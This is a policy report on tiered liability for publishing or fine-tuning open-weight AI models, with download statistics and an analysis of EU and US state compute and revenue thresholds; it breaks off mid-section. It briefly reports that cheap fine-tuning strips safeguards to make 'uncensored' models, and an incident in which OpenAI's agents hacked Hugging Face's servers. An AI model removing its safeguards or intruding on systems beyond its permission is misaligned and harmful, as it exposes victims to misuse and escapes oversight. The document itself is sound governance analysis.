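# Tiered Liability for Releasing or Fine-Tuning Capable AI Models by Scale of Supply

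## Who supplies AI models, and what kinds of legal responsibility can follow?

Under tiered liability, the law attaches different duties, liability or penalties to different classes of people who do similar things. For AI, this would mean that a large company that publishes a powerful model bears more liability for the resulting harm than a start-up, a hobbyist or someone who gives a copy to a friend. This is appealing because the company has lawyers, safety staff and money, and the hobbyist usually has none of them. The difficulty is that all of these suppliers may be passing on much the same file, and the victim of a crime that relied on it loses just as much whoever supplied it.

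A supplier here is anyone who makes a model available to another person, whether or not they charge for it. Scale of supply can mean the money a supplier earns, the number of copies or recipients, or the resources used to develop the model, and these measures often give different results.

### What a supplier supplies

AI models are supplied mostly as files of numbers called weights. The weights determine how a model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how training sets their values. The weights start out more or less random. A learning algorithm then feeds the model, say, the first five words of a sentence, compares its guess at the final word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the next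 guess will be slightly better. Developers repeat this on much of the text of the internet and measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations involved (FLOP). Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts.

A developer can sell the use of a model while keeping its weights private. Customers reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the developer can still update the safety filters, watch how people use the model, revoke a customer's access, or shut the system down. Some companies let customers adapt a closed model through the API, and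 Ramakrishnan notes that the developer can cut off the adapted version too.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training code and data, and some, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places five levels of access between a model that nobody outside the company can access and one released with weights, data and code free of restrictions. The important step for responsibility is making the weights downloadable, because the developer then loses every power on Zhang's list.

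The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models in certain categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

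Most people who work with published weights change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Fine-tuning can add a skill, such as answering legal questions, or make a model refuse certain requests, such as those for advice on making weapons. It takes far less knowledge, money and computing than training a model from scratch. Other methods need no new data. NTIA mentions storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, and merging several models into one. The result of any such change is a derivative model. The organisation that trained the original is the upstream developer, and whoever changes it is a downstream modifier.

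Many derivatives are useful, such as versions for minority languages or for taking medical notes. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from a series of published experiments that modification can also cheaply remove a developer's safeguards once the weights are public. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that several parties may have modified, repackaged or redistributed a model before an organisation obtains it, and that the original safeguards may be gone by then.

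### Why nobody can recall a published copy

The developer of an open-weight model can delete it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users download from one another, so no single party controls distribution. Flaws discovered after release are equally hard to repair. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

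Removing a model from the main platforms significantly hinders casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. GitHub, a code-sharing site, told NTIA that anything posted online is obscure by default. Few people may therefore ever find a file, even if anyone can download it.

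A court or regulator can order the operator of a closed model to change or withdraw it after something goes wrong, but a supplier that publishes a model's weights can take few further precautions after the upload.

Open release is not wrongful merely because it is irreversible. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. An incident reported by CBS News supports their argument. When OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers that month, the guardrails on advanced closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models to help investigate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which did not sign, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop; he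 thought the opposite at least as likely. A liability rule has to account for both possibilities, because a rule harsh enough to stop careless releases may also stop useful ones.

### Three kinds of legal responsibility

"Legal responsibility" can mean a regulatory duty, civil liability or criminal liability. They differ in who brings the case and what happens to the party found responsible.

A legislature or agency sets regulatory duties for developers in advance, such as testing their models or publishing a safety plan. The regulator can fine those who fail to comply, even if nobody has been harmed.

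Under civil liability, a person who suffers a loss can sue whoever caused it, and the court can order compensation. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, these claims fall under tort law, which applies by default. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, so AI developers already face possible claims without any new statute. But the victim must connect the loss to the defendant, which is difficult with AI. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which one.

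The state enforces criminal liability. A prosecutor has to prove an offence, which usually includes proving what the defendant knew or intended, and the punishment may be prison. The threat of prison can influence people with no money, on whom fines and damages have little effect. One event can lead to all three kinds of liability. For example, a regulator might fine a company for skipping a test while victims sue it and prosecutors investigate an employee.

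Civil liability depends heavily on the standard that the court applies. The ordinary standard is negligence, which makes a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge carelessness partly by whether the defendant broke a safety statute or ignored the customs of its industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a model without evaluating how criminals might misuse it and without reasonable safeguards. Within months, someone uses the model to build a computer worm that he could not have built without it, and the worm causes millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law, but a court might disagree. Judges tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable, and US states have reached quite different answers on the liability of gun manufacturers.

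Strict liability is liability for harm caused, whether or not the defendant was careless. Traditional examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Courts hesitate to add activities to that list. They also usually refuse to apply this form of strict liability to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands, as a model's weights do when the developer publishes them.

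Scholars disagree about whether the law should move in that direction for AI. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a web page connected with the American Law Institute, gives the main argument in favour. It says AI systems are so opaque that victims ordinarily cannot feasibly prove fault, so the companies that distribute them commercially should pay even without such proof. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence. He argues that a strictly liable developer pays for the harm its model does but cannot collect on most of the good it does for strangers, so it may hold back capabilities that would leave society better off. He also reports that negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under present US law. It remains open whether models count as "products", which would bring in a separate and partly stricter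 set of rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If the people who deploy agents face strict liability and cannot insure against it, they may decide not to use them at all.

Often more than one party will be liable, and the law then needs a rule for dividing the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can make any one of them pay the whole loss, and that party must then seek the others' shares from them. Suppose a court awards 10 million dollars against a laboratory and a downstream modifier, and assigns 90 per cent of the blame to the modifier, who owns only a car and some savings. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the damages a court could award. The victim can collect all 10 million from the laboratory, which would recover almost none of the modifier's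 9 million share. If each party owed only its own share, the laboratory would pay 1 million and the victim would receive little of the other 9 million.

### How size enters

Size can affect the outcome at several points, and lawmakers can grade one of them without grading the others.

Scale can decide who is covered, since a regulation may apply only to suppliers above some level of training compute or revenue. Commercial status can also matter. The EU's revised product liability rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. But an exemption from one body of law does not carry over to another, so a developer below a regulatory threshold still owes reasonable care to anyone it might foreseeably injure.

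Size can also change the standard of conduct. In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma want liability to follow organisational capacity, with companies such as Meta or NVIDIA bearing "appropriate responsibility" and smaller organisations and universities receiving protections in proportion to their resources. The findings of California's 2025 frontier AI statute instead refer to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The scale of the risks need not match the size of the supplier, so a student who supplied a dangerous enough model would owe little care on the capacity view and a good deal on the risk view.

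Compensation normally depends on the victim's loss, so small and large defendants owe the same amount for the same loss. In practice, the defendant's resources limit what it can pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that this matters even for large AI companies, because damages cannot give a firm a financial reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost more than the firm is worth. A legislature could also cap what small suppliers owe, or set fines as a share of turnover. In criminal law, scale can affect the severity of the sentence, as when a court treats the quantity of drugs as a measure of how serious a supply offence was.

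### Four suppliers

Four invented suppliers will serve as test cases. They are illustrations, and none of them depicts a real person or company.

A laboratory trains a model using 10^26 operations and publishes its weights. A hobbyist downloads a model, fine-tunes it for about 300 dollars (roughly 10^20 operations) and posts the result for free, and people download it 500,000 times. The price is realistic, since *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers retrained one of Meta's larger Llama 2 models for under 200 dollars of computing. A friend copies the hobbyist's file, unchanged, to one acquaintance. A seller runs a modified model on his own server and charges 200 subscribers for access.

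| Supplier | What the supplier does | Reach | Charge | Can the supplier withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Trains a model and publishes the weights | Anyone who downloads them | None for the weights | No |
| Hobbyist | Fine-tunes a model and posts it | 500,000 downloads | None | No |
| Friend | Copies the hobbyist's file | One acquaintance | None | No |
| Seller | Hosts a modified model | 200 subscribers | Subscription | Yes |

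The four suppliers rank differently depending on the measure of size. The laboratory used a million times as much computing as the hobbyist. The hobbyist's file has 2,500 downloads for every subscriber the seller has, but only the seller charges for the model. He is also the only one who could notice an alarming request and close the subscriber's account, so his one-man business is more like a closed-model company than like the laboratory. The friend is the smallest supplier by any measure, but if the acquaintance does serious damage, the friend is the one who handed over the file, and perhaps the only supplier who knew the recipient.

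Existing law does not settle a case like that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, and notes a dispute over whether such models should get special requirements or special exemptions. The question is which of the four should answer to a regulator, a victim or a criminal court for the harm, and whether that should depend on the scale at which each supplied the model.

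## How much of the supply comes from small suppliers?

Models from individuals' accounts received nearly 40 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. The site hosts more than two million models and provides the best evidence on how much small suppliers contribute. Most of those individuals reach almost nobody, but a few have rivalled Google and Meta. Because individuals' share is so large, a lighter tier for hobbyists could noticeably affect safety.

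### Who publishes and modifies models

Nobody has a full census of suppliers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes those who modify models as numerous, spread across the globe and likely to grow in number. They range from individuals to large corporations, so Williams and colleagues doubt that a single set of rules could fit them all.

Models are easier to count. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many records have a tag naming the "parent" model that the model was made from, and the researchers used these tags to build family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, and only two of those eighteen had descendants. Some other trees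 span nearly forty generations.

The records contain 191,072 links between a parent model and a model fine-tuned from it, or roughly one for every ten models on the site. The true share of derivatives must be higher, because this count leaves out compressed copies, merged models, adapters (small add-on files that change how a model behaves) and any model whose uploader didn't record its parent.

Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives have a page with wording that suggests software wrote it. In 15 per cent of the recorded parent-child pairs, the child has a different licence. The change is usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. They infer that the preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.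 That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if uploaders picked licences from a menu without reading the originals. Either way, the upstream developer's conditions often disappear after a generation or two, which would weaken a liability rule that relied on small suppliers to read those conditions and pass them on.

### Whose models people download

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which outsiders normally cannot see. Several of the researchers work for the company. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, with about 2.2 billion downloads between them. The million or so dropped models accounted for only 2.4 per cent of downloads.

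They then sorted downloads by the type of account that had posted the model:

| Type of account | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Individual with no listed affiliation | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Volunteer community | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| University | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

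These are shares of downloads, so they do not measure what proportion of models individuals upload. Most of the shift happened by 2023. Longpre and colleagues connect the shift with the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that thousands of people adapted to their own artistic styles. The individuals' share has been roughly flat since 2024, and among models created in the year to August 2025 it was lower, at 33.8 per cent. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) repeats the rise from 17 to 39 per cent but takes the figures from the same study, so it is not separate confirmation.

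Downloads are also very concentrated. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models over the whole period. These were about 0.15 per cent of the models on Hugging Face and accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Concentration may have increased since then. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of the company's figures for January to August, attributes 99.2 per cent of downloads to 1.5 per cent of repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores models).

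The share of downloads that comes from small suppliers depends on who gets credit for each download. If a volunteer group makes a compressed copy of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, a download of that copy could count for the group or for Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid and use each in different parts of their analysis. The choice matters because three groups that mostly repackage other people's models took over 22 per cent of downloads among models created in the most recent year. A court deciding who supplied a harmful copy would face much the same choice.

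### Models built for harm or without safeguards

Overall download figures mostly concern harmless models, so a few researchers have counted the worrying ones separately.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Almost all were made to produce realistic pictures of a particular real person. They were posted between November 2022 and December 2024 and had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted women.

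Not all of these variants are for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the Civitai set "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude". The researchers suspect that uploaders play down the sexual purpose to stay within the site's rules, which seems plausible, so the real proportion is unknown.

The 34,439 variants came from 2,804 accounts. One account had posted 975 of them, and about half of the accounts had posted only one. The variants had 14.9 million downloads in total, an average of about 430 each.

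For language models, researchers have mostly counted "uncensored" versions, which no longer refuse dangerous requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, identified 11,598 of them, less than 2 per cent of the more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones grew from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models under its content policy.

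The same study gives an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, but a few popular models pull it up. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten had at least 25 million of the roughly 179 million total. The typical uncensored model probably had far fewer than 15,000.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers a later period, from January 2024 to early March 2026, and gives more detail about the suppliers. It found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on an ordinary computer. At least 1,055 accounts produced originals. Of these, 61 per cent produced only one, while 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of all the originals. Repackaging was more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 per cent of the copies. This is one reason to consider hosts and repackagers as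 possible points of enforcement.

The number of producers is growing because the work has become easier. Until November 2025, people posted about 89 new uncensored originals a month. After the release of a tool that automated most of the work, the rate rose to about 338 a month, and the number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. If lawmakers design a tier for small suppliers around today's number, there may be several times as many by the time the law takes effect.

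These numbers are uncertain because 10a Labs used a language model, GPT-5, to sort its search results and did not have people check the sorting. It also counted repositories, so the same weights may appear several times. Other searches give different totals. For example, CBS News got more than 8,000 results from a single search term. Removing refusals also does not prove bad intent. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects built on or recommending uncensored models and classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, for example because they were designed for fraud or for writing malware, and the other 75 per cent as ambiguous. Still, in a 2025 study by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74 per cent of unsafe requests.

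### What a download count leaves out

Downloads are a proxy for use, and the errors run in both directions.

Some downloads are automated. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for certain files in a model's repository, so that a model stored in many pieces is not counted many times. But one computer can make the same request repeatedly, and Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that download figures are not deduplicated by user. A server that fetched a model every hour would add 8,760 downloads in a year. Longpre and colleagues' limit of one download per user per day would cut this to 365, though the server is only one user. They report that vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small old model for its own testing, and that hardly anybody uses that model. To limit the problem, they based many of their results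 only on downloads within a year of a model's creation.

Hugging Face's download count for a popular uncensored model may miss a large part of its spread, because people can also get the model from other sites. 10a Labs found that 43 per cent of the software projects in its sample mentioned Ollama, a separate service for running models on one's own computer, while 14 per cent mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues' logs also cover only models that were still public when they collected the data, so a model that Hugging Face had already taken down for being dangerous would not appear. Hawkins and colleagues note that they could not see models shared in private communities.

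Even with a perfect count of copies, we would not know what people did with them. Someone may download a deepfake model and never open it, or use it to make thousands of images.

The four suppliers from the previous section would appear very differently in these data. The laboratory belongs in the company row of the table above. The hobbyist belongs in the row for individuals, where he would be unusually popular. His model has 500,000 downloads, about 190 times the average of roughly 2,600 for the models that Longpre and colleagues kept. The seller might appear as a single download, made when he fetched the model for his server, although 200 people use it. The friend does not appear as a supplier. Hugging Face may have logged his download of the hobbyist's file, but it cannot know that he copied it for an acquaintance.

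Nobody knows how much of the supply passes between friends. The amount might be small, since anyone who wants a public model can download it, but sharing between friends might matter more for models that the main sites have removed.

### Small in money, large in reach

None of these studies recorded what suppliers earn or how many people work for them. An "individual" on Hugging Face may be a well-paid professional, and a "company" may be two founders with no income. So we cannot calculate how much of the supply comes from suppliers with little money to pay damages.

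But it is clear that a supplier with little money or staff can have a very large reach. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of developers over the whole period, one personal account took 5.3 per cent of downloads and another took 4.7 per cent. Google had 6.5 per cent, Meta 4.6 per cent and OpenAI 3.6 per cent. (This ranking counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation.)

The repackaging of uncensored models is similar. One of the three accounts that made most of the copies belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, apparently mostly automatically, given the number. 10a Labs attributes another 127 copies to a conversion service with three staff. Copying and converting files takes little labour, so a supplier's headcount is a poor indicator of its output.

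The 34,439 deepfake variants on Civitai, which mostly depict women who never agreed to it, were downloaded 14.9 million times. Users can tip uploaders in the site's own currency, but the tips for all the variants came to only about 1,500 dollars. That is roughly 54 cents per uploader, or one cent for every hundred downloads. Some uploaders may earn money elsewhere, for instance by taking private commissions, which Hawkins and colleagues' figures would not include. Even if they earned a hundred times as much from such work, the total would be 150,000 dollars, or about one cent per download.

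The typical hobbyist is not necessarily dangerous. Over half of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads, and most producers of uncensored models posted only one. But a revenue threshold would treat these people the same as the few whose models spread widely.

Commercial and unpaid supply also overlap. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a developer whom 10a Labs describes as hobbyist in origin. Other accounts have since posted 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. A law that exempted anyone who supplies models for free could still cover Venice.ai for selling access, but it would probably exempt most of the people who posted copies of the same model.

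## Which AI regulations already set lighter duties for smaller suppliers?

The European Union and three American states have rules for developers of powerful AI models, but these do not cover almost anyone who only modifies a model or passes it on. Lawmakers set the thresholds mainly by training compute. The states also use annual revenue, and the EU lightens the duties for models released under a free and open licence. None of the thresholds is based on downloads, although a few individuals rival Google and Meta by that measure.

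These thresholds do not determine who owes compensation. The three state statutes leave duties under other laws in place, and the EU's guidelines do not apply to liability law.

| Rule | What it measures | Who has duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Developers that put such a model on the EU market | Fines |
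| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | The same developers, with extra duties | Fines |
| EU guideline on modifiers | More than one third of the original model's training compute | The modifier, for the modification | Fines |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above 500 million dollars of annual revenue | Frontier developers | Up to 1 million dollars per violation, above the revenue line only |
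| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same, except universities doing academic research | Up to 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations, above the revenue line only |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same, with yearly audits above the revenue line | The same as New York |

### The EU counts operations and rewards openness

The EU's AI Act places duties on whoever develops a "general-purpose AI model" and puts it on the European market. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Developers would struggle to check their own models against that description, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate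 text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computing.

The threshold of 10^23 training operations is only indicative. The rules don't cover a model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech, but they can cover a model trained with fewer than 10^23 if it is unusually versatile.

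Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, records that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission raised it because its sample models below 10^23 came from non-commercial developers, such as academic groups, that had trained them only for research. The Commission judged these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. So although the threshold is a count of operations, the Commission set it partly by looking at who the suppliers were.

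Developers of models trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Heavier duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that these models match the most advanced ones and therefore carry "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to have a significant impact across the EU market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can argue that its model is less capable than presumed, but must meet the extra duties until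 the Commission accepts the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models, which gives regulators some way to deal with a model that was trained with less compute but turned out to be dangerous.

A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify, it must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model without paying. A licence that restricts who may use the model or for what, as Meta's Llama licences do, would probably not qualify.

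The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are transparent by nature. Developers who charge for a model lose the exemption, probably because charging restricts access and so weakens the case for accepting openness in place of paperwork. Models with systemic risk don't qualify either. Publishing their weights lets outsiders inspect them, but it doesn't test the models or prevent misuse, which are the purposes of the extra duties.

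These rules apply regardless of the developer's size. A multinational that gives away a model trained with 10^24 operations gets the same exemption as a university group, and a start-up whose model passes 10^25 operations faces the same presumption as Google. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Most small suppliers of AI models modify somebody else's model, so the EU rule that matters most to them is the one for when a modified model counts as new. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does if the modifier has made a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to a law firm's summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Regulators decide this case by case, but generally presume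 a significant change if the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

Very few modifiers use close to a third of the original model's training compute. If training the original took 10^26 operations, a third is about 3.3×10^25, some 330,000 times the 10^20 that the hobbyist used for fine-tuning. At his price of 300 dollars for 10^20 operations, a modification of that size would cost around 100 million dollars.

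Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original model took, since developers don't always publish the figure. This makes no difference for the hobbyist. The smallest models that normally count as general-purpose took 10^23 operations, and one third of that, 3.3×10^22, is still 330 times what he used. Repeated modification also adds little computing. Some family trees on Hugging Face run to nearly forty generations, but if forty hobbyists each used 10^20 operations to modify the version before theirs, they would together have used 4×10^21, or one part in 25,000 of a 10^26 original.

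The Commission chose a high threshold because it wants the "vast majority of developers" to be able to build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Even a modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data.

The one-third threshold is sensible for identifying people who have in effect built a new model. It is much less sensible for identifying people who strip a model's safeguards, which can cost only a few hundred dollars. The "significant change" test mentions systemic risk, so a regulator could argue that an uncensored version of a very capable model is a significant change however little computing it took. That argument would fail under the Commission's question-and-answer page, which describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass one third. But the guidelines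 are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the question remains open.

### Three American states use compute and then revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

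Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report that covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and how to contact the developer. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who report concerns.

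A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

California's attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, and at most 1 million dollars per violation. A smaller frontier developer that never publishes its report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the statute. Its main legal risk is a lawsuit from employees it punishes for whistleblowing. The penalties are modest even for large developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, 1 million dollars is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and the share is smaller for larger companies.

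The statute covers a narrow class of harm. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. Most of the harm from the deepfake variants on Civitai would fall outside this definition even if their uploaders were frontier developers.

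New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than 100 million dollars in total on computing, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered some models made by distillation, which uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state later dropped the distillation rule and the cost thresholds and adopted California's revenue threshold. The maximum penalty fell from 10 million dollars to 1 million for a first violation and from 30 million to 3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

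The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's almost word for word. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California, New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large frontier developers to register with the state and share the cost of running the regulator's office. Another difference is that New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, a lighter tier based on the kind of institution rather than its size.

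New York's change from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold particularly affects well-funded developers with few customers. An investor-funded start-up that spent 300 million dollars on computing and trained a model above 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the original text, even with almost no sales. The amended text treats it as an ordinary frontier developer, so it faces no penalty for failing to report an incident until its sales pass 500 million dollars, although its model could be as capable as any on the market.

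Illinois uses the same two thresholds in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. Large frontier developers must register from 1 January 2027, and from 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the act the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. As in the other two states, only developers above the revenue threshold face penalties for breaking the main duties, and the attorney general brings the case. Illinois and New York state expressly that their acts give private individuals no right to sue over violations.

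### Does a modifier inherit the original model's compute?

Suppose a company uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that another developer trained with more than 10^26. The company's own computing is one ten-thousandth of the American threshold, so it becomes a frontier developer only if the other developer's computing counts as its own. The three statutes leave some room for argument about whether it does.

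The case for inheritance rests on how the statutes count computing power. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That phrase doesn't require the same developer to have trained the preceding model. On this reading, the company's version is itself a frontier model because the original run brings the total above 10^26 operations.

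In California and New York, by contrast, the better reading is that someone who modifies a model does not inherit the compute used to train the original. Both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and the company in the example used only 10^22 operations. The California legislature also said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If modifiers did inherit the original compute, every hobbyist who fine-tuned and posted such a model would have to write a transparency report and watch for safety incidents.

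Illinois is less clear about whether fine-tuning counts. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. Those specifications count the original training run, and Illinois omits California's wording about what the person has used. A lawyer could therefore argue more easily that fine-tuning a large enough model makes someone a frontier developer. But "using" most naturally refers to the person's own computing, and the difference may be only tidier drafting.

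Whether a fine-tuner inherits the compute used to train the original model hardly matters for hobbyists, because the main penalties in all three states start at 500 million dollars of revenue. It could matter a lot to a bank or retailer that earns several billion dollars a year and gives its customers a fine-tuned version of a powerful open-weight model. If the company inherited the original compute, that one release would make it a large frontier developer. It would then need a safety framework and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, for a model it had barely altered. Otherwise, it would have no duties under these acts.

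### The four suppliers under the EU and Californian rules

Assume that the hobbyist, the friend and the seller all supply versions of the laboratory's model.

The laboratory trained its model with 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so it gets no open-source exemption and must notify the Commission, test the model and report incidents. California's statute covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it does not yet apply. But later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total, so one further round of training would bring the model under the statute. The laboratory's duties would then depend on its revenue. With 600 million dollars a year, it would have to publish a safety framework and would face penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. With 400 million, it would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but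 would face no civil penalty if it did neither.

The hobbyist's fine-tuning falls far below California's threshold and the EU's one-third threshold, so he has no duties under either set of rules unless his version is found to significantly change the systemic risk, an argument that has not been tested. His 500,000 downloads do not count under either set of rules.

The friend did no training. In the EU, a developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, and this file was already available. California's definition of "deploy" covers what he did, since it includes making a frontier model available to a third party for use or copying. But only frontier developers have duties when they deploy a model, and he isn't one.

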